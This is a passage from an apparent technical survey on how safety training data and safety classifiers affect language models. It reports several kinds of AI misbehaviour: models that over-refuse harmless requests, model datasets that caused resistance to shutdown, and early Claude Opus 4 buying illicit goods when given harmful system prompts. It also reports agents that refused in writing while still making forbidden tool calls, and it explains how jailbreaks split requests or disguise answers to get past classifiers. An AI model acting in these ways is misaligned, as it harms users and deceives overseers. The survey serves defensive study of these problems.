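These small datasets caused large losses. Training on DirectRefusal cut accuracy on the harder mathematics test from 81.4% to 10.2%. The damage did not show up in the safety scores, which were nearly perfect.

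Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between the model's own way of writing and the responses in these sets, which other models or people wrote. SFT changes the weights most on text the model would be unlikely to produce, so training it to imitate a different style may also disturb its reasoning.

To test this, the researchers had s1.1-7B rewrite its own training data. For each example, the model restated the reasoning and then the final answer in its own words. The researchers kept the original text whenever the output was longer than 5,000 tokens or contained comments about the task instead of a rewrite. They then trained a fresh copy of s1.1-7B on the resulting data. The third column shows its accuracies.

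In the first of two further experiments with DirectRefusal, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of original examples grew. In the second, the researchers kept the total at 600 examples and increased the rewritten share from zero to 100%, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The second result is better evidence for their explanation because the requests and the number of examples stayed the same.

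They also found that models with larger losses wrote mathematics answers less like those of the original model. This is weaker evidence, since a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause. Length may matter too. The reasoning in DirectRefusal is very short, so the model may have learned to stop reasoning early, and the rewriting may have restored some of the missing length. The loss also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues, who made STAR-1, had trained other reasoning models on it, and those models lost only one to three points.

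Rewriting the responses restored only part of the lost accuracy, and it sometimes made the model less safe. After training on the rewritten DirectRefusal, the model responded safely to 91.2% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 98.8% after training on the original. In a version with 32 billion parameters, rewriting raised average accuracy from 47.0% to 60.1%, still below the 68.4% measured before safety training. The share of safe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

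Training only a small adapter on the rewritten data looked even better, with 59.2% average accuracy and 98.7% safe responses. However, training the same adapter on the original responses left the three main safety scores unchanged. That training probably failed to affect the model much, so comparing the two runs reveals little about the effect of rewriting. The results do suggest that a developer should try an adapter before retraining all the weights.

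Rewriting examples in the model's own words can also conflict with rewriting them to fit stated principles, which Kutasov and colleagues did. A developer could first rewrite the examples to fit the principles, have the target model restate them, and then check that the reasons are still there. An even simpler precaution is to use the smallest number of examples that gives good safety, because the loss grew with the number of examples.

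### One flaw that spreads

The third side effect is the hardest to anticipate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a broader set of 48.

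*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control experiments that helped to isolate the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. So the model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant, which was that it was harming users who trusted it.

Later experiments reproduced the effect with other flaws and other models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) lists results from training on harmful advice and from models as small as half a billion parameters. It also lists results from training on demonstrations of cheating on a scoring system, even after researchers had removed anything harmful from the demonstrations. Even innocent data can shift a model's identity. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a model that behaved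 as if it lived in the 19th century after training on outdated names for birds.

Fine-tuning likely changes behaviour beyond its examples by strengthening a character the model already learned in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies directions in the model's internal state that exist before fine-tuning and underlie the broad misbehaviour. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. Small sets of good examples may work in the same way, by changing how the model represents the assistant's character. If so, a consistent fault in such a set can affect behaviour just as broadly.

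A safety set could easily contain such a fault. Its refusals might teach the model to lie by claiming ignorance of something the model knows, or by inventing a danger to discourage the user. None of these experiments trained on a safety set with that flaw, so the size of the risk is unknown. But simple errors may be enough to harm a model's behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on a finding that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more inclined towards malice. Someone with access to the training data could also plant a flaw deliberately.

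### Why reading or diluting the data is not enough

Careful reading catches some of these problems but probably misses many. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine-learning researchers datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset caused. An answer was correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused. The researchers were correct 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, which scored that high because most of the datasets caused several behaviours. A frontier model was correct 86% of the time, partly because it often answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, which was true for 67% of the datasets.

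The experiment is a hard test because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that look natural and have unexpected effects. But they also cite a case in a commercial model. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic discovered that training data on business skills had made it more dishonest, and left that data out of the next version.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing benign data with insecure code can hide emergent misalignment. This is relevant to the objection that nobody trains a real product on insecure code alone, and to an argument for mixing in benign data that *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* relays. The researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat responses. On the eight standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked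 for the answer inside a code template, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data had a similar weakness. It behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials.

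Further training on good examples was a better remedy, though not a complete one. After training on 10,000 good chat responses, the GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when questions used the code template. If the developer still has the earlier model, finding the faulty examples and retraining that model without them is safer.

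The standard questions can also miss changes that need no cue. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour on 3,202 items. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the possible worsening that took place. Averaged over the models, one faulty mathematics dataset scored zero on the eight standard questions but 0.31 on deception. (The untrained models already failed 46% to 70% of the deception items, so 0.31 corresponds to an increase of roughly 9 to 17 percentage points.)

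Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The models also varied widely in how much they changed, with average scores from 0.001 to 0.565 and no clear relation to size. A dataset that was harmless to one model could therefore harm another. These results come from one training run per combination, so individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

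### A small before-and-after test

About 600 prompts are enough to show all three side effects, provided the effects are fairly large.

| Side effect | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 200 harmless look-alikes: 100 from XSTest, 100 close to the safety set's own topics | Prompts answered before training and refused afterwards |
| Lost ability | 200 problems with checkable answers, from mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following | Problems solved before training and failed afterwards |
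| Broad change | The eight standard questions, each in a plain version and one resembling the training data, with 100 answers to each; 100 items on deception and 100 on discrimination | Change in the rate of bad answers, separately for each group |

Deception and discrimination have their own items because Domingues and colleagues found that the standard questions missed changes in these two most often. The versions that resemble the training data should use its system prompt, format and subject matter. If the developer has trained on XSTest prompts, the look-alikes have to come from another test.

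Running the same prompts on both models makes a small test more powerful. Suppose $b$ look-alikes go from answered to refused and $c$ go the other way. If training had no effect, either direction would be equally likely, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}} \qquad (b \neq c).$$

This is the exact McNemar test, which Menezes and colleagues used to compare models. If the model newly refuses six prompts and newly answers none that it used to refuse, $p = 0.03$. If training makes the model refuse an extra 5% of harmless requests and changes nothing else, there is more than a 90% chance that 200 prompts will include at least six new refusals.

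Losses of ability are harder to detect because some answers change between correct and wrong by chance. If a fifth of the answers change this way, 200 problems will reliably reveal a drop of about nine percentage points, which is enough to detect the losses in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Detecting a drop of three points would take about 1,700 problems, which is still practical when a program can check the answers.

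All of these measurements need answers that the model writes freely, because training metrics can be badly misleading. In one of Menezes and colleagues' failed attempts at preference tuning, the model ranked refusals above harmful answers almost perfectly during training but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

Ability results also help interpret the other results. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that loses more than five points of ability while its behaviour gets worse, because a less capable model can give false answers without having become more deceptive. They also train a control model on the same prompts with good responses. For a safety set, the equivalent is a copy trained on the same general data without the safety examples. If that copy loses as much reasoning ability as the safety-trained model, the general data probably caused the loss.

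## Training a separate classifier from a written policy

The strongest case for narrow safety data comes from safety classifiers, which don't change the chat model's weights and so can't damage its reasoning. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block detailed help with one kind of catastrophic harm, such as chemical weapons, and pass everything else to the chat model. Their training data covers few topics but includes many examples, which Sharma and colleagues generated from written rules.

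These classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need detailed, correct answers about nearly all of them. A prompt that extracts one answer would therefore help them far less than a universal jailbreak.

### From written rules to training examples

The method starts with a constitution that lists restricted and permitted kinds of content. The restricted list for chemical weapons covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as getting around export controls and supplier checks. The permitted list is much longer and includes harmless chemistry, such as how soap works, and ordinary subjects such as gardening. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as help with a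 phishing scam, because the chat model is meant to stop those.

A language model without safety training then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Automatic transformations add variety by translating the examples, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination. These changes are meant to preserve meaning, so each new example keeps the original's label.

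For an early prototype, the researchers also generated attacks automatically. A model outlined a long conversation designed to get past the safeguards, then filled in the outline. Many of the attacks produced harmful-looking text that didn't answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with those of an unguarded model. They balanced these with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two sets generally made up less than 2% of the training samples.

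The later chemical-weapons classifiers were trained without this data because its harmless questions were too similar to the restricted categories, which made the labels noisy. Both versions were also trained on ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms.

### A score that changes with each token

The first generation has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier checks the request, and the output classifier checks the answer, updating its score with each new token so that the system can cut off an answer partway through.

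The training labels describe whole answers, so the output classifier learns to predict from each opening portion whether the full answer will be harmful. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(h,\; p(t_{1:k})\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $t_{1:k}$ is its first $k$ tokens, $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $p$ is the predicted probability of harm. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The other term, with weight $\lambda$, trains the model on ordinary text prediction as well, which helps to keep it from overfitting.

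In use, the system can't withdraw a decision to stop, so during training the researchers gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score up to that token. Making the full replacement from the start can make training unstable, because each example then affects the weights through only one token.

An output classifier could label complete answers correctly and still stop harmful ones too late. The researchers checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, cutting each blocked answer at the point where its score crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or about 1.2% of attempts, the answers already contained harmful information by that point.

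### What each part of the data contributes

The researchers tested the parts of the method by removing or shrinking them. They then compared how many attacks the resulting classifiers caught at the same fixed limits on false alarms.

Adding examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40% compared with classifiers trained without them, which still had the pool of ordinary harmless text. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because a classifier that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. Removing any one of the three permitted groups (harmless chemistry, harmful requests outside chemistry, and harmless requests outside chemistry, such as gardening and essay writing) also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

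More training data made the classifiers substantially more robust, and transforming the data in more ways generally helped too. The closest test to training on only a few examples gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32 examples in its prompt instead. Sonnet did worse as a classifier than a system trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Classifiers trained from a base model did better than those trained from a chat model, probably because a chat model has already learned a broader idea of harm, which might cover all discussion of explosives. A chat model's existing tendency to refuse is why ten examples can have such a large effect when the goal is to make it refuse, but training a classifier for one written policy has to undo part of that tendency.

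A few hundred examples can still fill a specific gap in an otherwise trained classifier. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that was weak on prompts about crime. Its developers added 340 synthetic crime prompts written in the style of the test prompts, and the F1 score for that category rose from 0.675 in an early version to 0.985 in a later one. The effect was smaller in a controlled comparison, where removing only those prompts from the best configuration lowered the average score across categories by 4.6 points.

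### How the first generation performed

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which they note was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

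The average increase in refusals is small, but it is much larger for people who work on chemistry. In a sample of 1,000 real chats about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% the model had refused by itself. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. A developer who checks only general traffic would hardly notice this, because few users ask such questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

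The researchers ran a harder test on a different system, a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so nobody could have used it in a product.

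Partial success may still matter less than it appears. At full detail, the best attacker got answers to six of the ten questions across all attempts combined. Sharma and colleagues use this to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a process with $N$ steps. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If 60% of steps get a full answer and the rest get half the detail, the chance of completing the whole process is

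$$(0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5)^N = 0.77^N.$$

For 50 steps, the chance of success is about two in a million, compared with about 8% with an unguarded model. This calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts, so it probably exaggerates the protection a lot. A real attacker could notice that a step had failed and ask again.

A public demo in February 2025 challenged participants to get past Anthropic's classifiers on eight chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker, because automatic grading showed them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the result shows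 that such classifiers can be broken.

### The gap between request and answer

Anthropic's further testing found two weaknesses in the first generation. Some attacks split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces inside a longer text and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the request. Both kinds of attack worked because one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer without access to the request.

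More disguised answers in the training data would not obviously fix this. Let $x$ be the request, $y$ the answer, and $h$ equal to 1 if the exchange is harmful. A classifier that reads only the answer can at best learn

$$\Pr(h = 1 \mid y),$$

which averages over all the requests that could have led to that answer. If the answer reads like cookery advice, nearly all of those requests are about cooking, and the correct estimate is close to zero. The information that makes this particular exchange harmful is in $x$. More data would bring the classifier closer to this best estimate, but it can't supply a missing input.

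The case is less clear for split requests, because the input classifier does receive all the pieces. More examples might have helped there, although there are very many ways to hide a request in a long text.

These attacks also make the model less capable, which limits their value. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This difference is concerning because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

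### The 2026 redesign

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request and needed no new training data. An ordinary input classifier, trained as before, also worked well when it received the answer as it was being written. This suggests that the main problem was what the classifiers could read rather than how many examples they had trained on. However, the exchange classifier was also larger than the old output classifier, which may explain part of the improvement.

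The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra compute, because the user gets no refusal unless the second stage agrees. The first classifier can therefore be much less precise than one that blocks exchanges by itself.

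The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers the chat model has already computed. If $\psi_t$ is the list of internal activations at token $t$, the probe's score is

$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b,$$

with learned weights $w$ and a learned constant $b$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

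Training the probe raises a problem that the old output classifier also had. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words, so labels for whole exchanges push the probe towards a score of 50% on an opening that is perfectly innocent. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens, to give $\bar z_t$, and weighted each token's loss by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}}}.$$

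A token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much in the loss as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore rate the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no increase in loss, as long as it detects the harmful part later. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm accounts for most of the loss. Attacks succeeded more often against probes trained without the averaging or the weighting.

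The probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the training data, whereas the first-generation fine-tuned classifiers had kept improving with more. A probe has far fewer weights to train, and the chat model has already computed most of the text representation it needs. The amount of data needed therefore depends on what the developer trains, even when the policy is the same.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of their two scores determines the decision. The combination caught more attacks than either alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

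Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each of the four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
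| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are so small that the true rates could differ widely from these. The researchers also changed the test for the last two systems by replacing half the questions, changing the rewards, and giving attackers sample questions with grading guides. The sample questions and guides improved the attackers' submissions, which probably made the test harder for the newer systems. The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in robustness.

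The two-stage cascade also shows the limits of paying the public to find attacks. No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' count of five therefore doesn't measure what a well-resourced attacker could find. The paper reports no universal jailbreak of the final system after more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

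Anthropic has since tried to replace its bounty participants with automation. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many substantial jailbreaks as all the participants combined, and it marked the goal as completed in October 2026.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The rebuilt version of the older design in the table had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for a drop of only about a third. The rest presumably came from other changes, such as the choice of thresholds. According to the same post, the system adds roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

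Even a very good classifier protects only the traffic that goes through it. During the first bounty programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which briefly made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a much larger lapse, in which the classifiers for biological weapons were off for those chats over 11 months. No change to the training data would have prevented either problem.

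### HaloGuard 1.0 and paired prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same method to a much broader policy of 2,940 subcategories, using about 1.26 million records. Its classifiers are available for anyone to download and judge only requests. The developers also describe weekly cycles in which people attack the classifier and the successful attacks are used to retrain it.

The developers' main tool is the paired counterfactual, a harmful prompt and a harmless one that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, a request about using accelerants to commit arson might be paired with a question about how fire investigators detect them. Like the look-alikes in Less is Safer, the harmless prompts stop the classifier from relying on alarming words, but here every harmful subcategory has its own set of harmless prompts.

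Each twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history or forensics, and mustn't contain operational detail. The developers also apply disguises such as role-play or unusual formatting to both sides, so that a disguise by itself doesn't signal harm. They put each pair, with all its translations and variants, entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier could train on one half of a pair and be tested on the other.

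Nobody has measured what the pairs contribute, because *HaloGuard 1.0* includes no version trained without them. Such examples seem to help, since Sharma and colleagues got better results with their permitted list. But they may help only when the labels are reliable, since the same researchers had trouble with harmless questions that were too similar to restricted content.

The smaller HaloGuard model has 0.8 billion parameters and averages a standard F1 score of 90.9 on seven public tests. The best competitor, with 7 billion parameters, averages 87.0, and one with 27 billion averages about 70. On the Aegis test, however, the small HaloGuard model scores 86.7 and a competitor scores 91.4. Two of its largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and its developers used prompts from the training portions of both datasets as style examples. Some of its advantage may therefore come from familiarity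 with the style of the test prompts.

On English tests, the small model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers reviewed 1,420 errors from two consecutive rounds of their English benchmark and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men. They judged these cases by their own constitution, so the review mainly shows that the classifier follows their policy, which may not suit another developer.

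Despite a large dataset and careful pairing, the small model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones in the multilingual evaluation, compared with 16% to 23% in the other groups. An earlier design had translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. Translating both the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

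Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, slightly more than in the European, East Asian and Arabic-script data, where the classifier did much better. These are the developers' own figures, and they don't support the developers' explanation that the two weakest groups had too few harmful examples. The cause is still unclear, and English tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

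### Why a few topics are enough here

Narrow data works for constitutional classifiers largely because their task is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues needed training on advice about dilemmas to change how a model acts as an agent. By contrast, a chemical-weapons classifier only has to recognise chemical-weapons content in new disguises, not fraud or self-harm, and a developer can generate many of those disguises automatically.

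It also helps that the developer can write down most of the boundary in advance. An international treaty lists the chemicals, so a model can generate examples whose labels are mostly right from the start. This would be harder for manipulation or harassment, where the same sentence can be cruel or friendly depending on who sends it.

A classifier outputs a single score, so the developer can set a threshold for blocking, a control that a fine-tuned chat model lacks. If the classifier blocks too much, the developer can raise the threshold without retraining. If a new attack gets through, the developer can add examples of it and retrain the classifier without changing the chat model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked one specific jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That is good evidence that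 the classifier fixed a known weakness, but little evidence of how well it would block a new technique.

A classifier trained on a narrow policy ignores whatever the policy leaves out. Anthropic now also has Claude assess each conversation for many kinds of harm right after it responds. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that since June 2026 these assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

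## Listing the situations the data leaves out

A chat model, like a classifier with a narrow policy, can fail in situations that its safety data leaves out. The chat model's failures are harder to predict because it may or may not apply what it learned from other situations. The gaps in the data often have causes so ordinary that nobody looks for them.

### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training

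Early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful system prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes this as the most concerning issue found in testing. One system prompt made the model a shopping assistant for illegal markets and told it not to moralise. When a user asked for weapons-grade nuclear material, the model searched simulated marketplaces, recommended a seller and explained how to pay. In other simulations, early versions bought fentanyl and stolen identities and gave advice on attacking infrastructure.

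The failure consistently required a custom system prompt. Without one, the model was normally very reluctant to comply with such requests, so a test containing only harmful user messages would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic's largest source of evidence on this kind of behaviour was an automated auditor, a Claude model that holds conversations with the model under test. The auditor could write system prompts, invent tools and their output, and go back to try a different message, which let it test situations that the training data didn't include. Researchers gave it 207 instructions about what to investigate and ran them on each new version of the model.

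While looking for the cause, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but it doesn't think the omission was the sole cause, and it also had to change the fine-tuning in several other ways. Fortune reported only that restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem, which makes the case look simpler than it was. The system card doesn't separate the effect of the dataset from the effects of the other changes.

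The repair seems to have worked. Early versions almost always complied when system prompts asked for help deceiving an app's users, for instance by selling them sham medical products. The final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. The remaining failures generally required both a harmful system prompt and a long passage that the attacker had written as the start of the model's answer. Because the repair used a few prompts from the auditor's conversations, Anthropic gave the auditor extra instructions that approached the same problems from other angles.

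The gap also affected tests for sabotage and deception. Apollo Research, an outside group, ran these tests on an early version and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic thinks the model's deference to system prompts explains most but not all of the results, because in most of the tests Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final version.

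One dataset held all the examples in which the system prompt gave the harmful instruction, so one mistake removed all of them. The team would have found that none were left if it had sorted the examples by who gave the harmful instruction and counted those that actually entered the training run, rather than the files it had prepared.

### Chat examples for a model that uses tools

The same generation of models had a larger gap that was not an accident. Their safety data had almost no examples with tools, because people had mostly used earlier models for chatting. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap explains most of the misbehaviour in their honeypot tests, because it left the model to fall back on pretraining, including science fiction about AIs. They also considered that the safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or that the training for other abilities might have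 encouraged it.

The evidence is fairly good but doesn't rule out the alternatives. Better safety examples and synthetic documents both reduced misbehaviour. Misbehaviour also fell during RL in a model trained without the documents, which would be surprising if the rewards were teaching misconduct. But that RL used only harmlessness tasks, so it is weak evidence about training for other abilities.

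The research-sabotage test gives more direct support. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when it was given a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although its rate as Claude was still quite high. This matters because companies often build products on a model and rename the assistant. The result comes from only one scenario and one model, though, and an unfamiliar name might also have made the scenario seem more like fiction.

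If the gap lies in the setting, a developer may be able to narrow it without writing new harmful requests. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 with RL on several sets of tasks. The original tasks covered many topics, but nearly all of them had a harmful request or jailbreak in the user's message and either a short system prompt or none. For some tasks, the researchers left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and a longer, more varied system prompt, which might describe a situation where helping was supposedly acceptable. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present, so even the modified tasks looked little like the honeypot tests.

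The model improved faster on the honeypot tests when its training mix included the modified tasks. The researchers describe the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial in their introduction but call the improvement "small but significant" in their results section, which is probably the safer description. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. Still, a developer can attach the product's real tool definitions to existing safety examples in an afternoon.

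*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often refusals in chat fail to carry over to tool use. The researchers wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One was an ordinary chat message, and another came with tools for tasks such as retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged forbidden actions, such as filling in a required approval field with "skip approval".

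| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure mostly reflects how rarely it uses tools. It called one for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. In the matched requests, only the versions with tools named the tool to use, which may have encouraged some of the calls.

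However, the wording is probably not the main cause. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of the best models available in February 2026, with prompts that either named the tools or only described a goal. This difference significantly affected only GPT-5.2. The system prompt mattered much more. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when asked in the system prompt to check that each action was authorised, but in only 16% when encouraged there to use its tools.

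Some models refused in writing but made the forbidden call in the same run. With the encouraging system prompt, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came in runs where it also made the call. Someone who judged only the final message would have counted those runs as safe.

The gap is sometimes narrower. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that accept images as well as text, tool use raised every model's rate of failing to refuse, but by an average of only 5.7 percentage points.

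Training on chat examples alone can also make tool use safer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuned seven small models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved a tool. They measured how often each model fetched a web page to help with a harmful request. The rate fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three of the models, which still fetched pages for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four gave no clear result. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and another produced garbled calls. The researchers trained each model only once and call the experiment a pilot. Fetching a page is also a milder action than making a payment or deleting a file.

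Chat data can help make agents safer, and the difficult-advice dataset worked well without any examples of tool use. But how much carries over varies widely between models, and a developer can't predict it from refusal rates in chat. If the product has tools, the safety data should include some examples in which the model could use them.

### Prompts that drop out while the data is being made

A team can plan for a situation, write prompts for it and still end up with few examples, because most pipelines discard prompts that don't yield an acceptable response. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured this loss while making data on political persuasion. They wanted a model that would refuse to write propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. For each of 40,293 harmful prompts, they told the model Qwen3 8B to refuse, then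 used a classifier to check whether it had. The usual method would have dropped the 8,009 prompts (19.9%) that had no accepted refusal after one attempt each.

The researchers suggest that the dropped prompts may be the hardest ones. This is plausible, because a model that answers a prompt even when told to refuse badly needs training on it. But they haven't shown this, and some of the failures could have come from bad luck in sampling or classifier mistakes.

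If they are right, the loss also changes the mix of the remaining data. Let $h$ be the share of hard prompts at the start, and let $a_h$ and $a_e$ be the shares of hard and easy prompts that get an acceptable response. After filtering, the share of hard prompts is

$$h' = \frac{h\,a_h}{h\,a_h + (1-h)\,a_e}.$$

Suppose that 10% of the prompts have a disguised purpose, and that the pipeline gets an acceptable refusal for 37% of those and 85% of the rest. The pipeline then loses about 20% of all prompts, much as in the real case. The share of disguised prompts falls from 10% to 4.6%, but someone checking only the total count would not see this drop.

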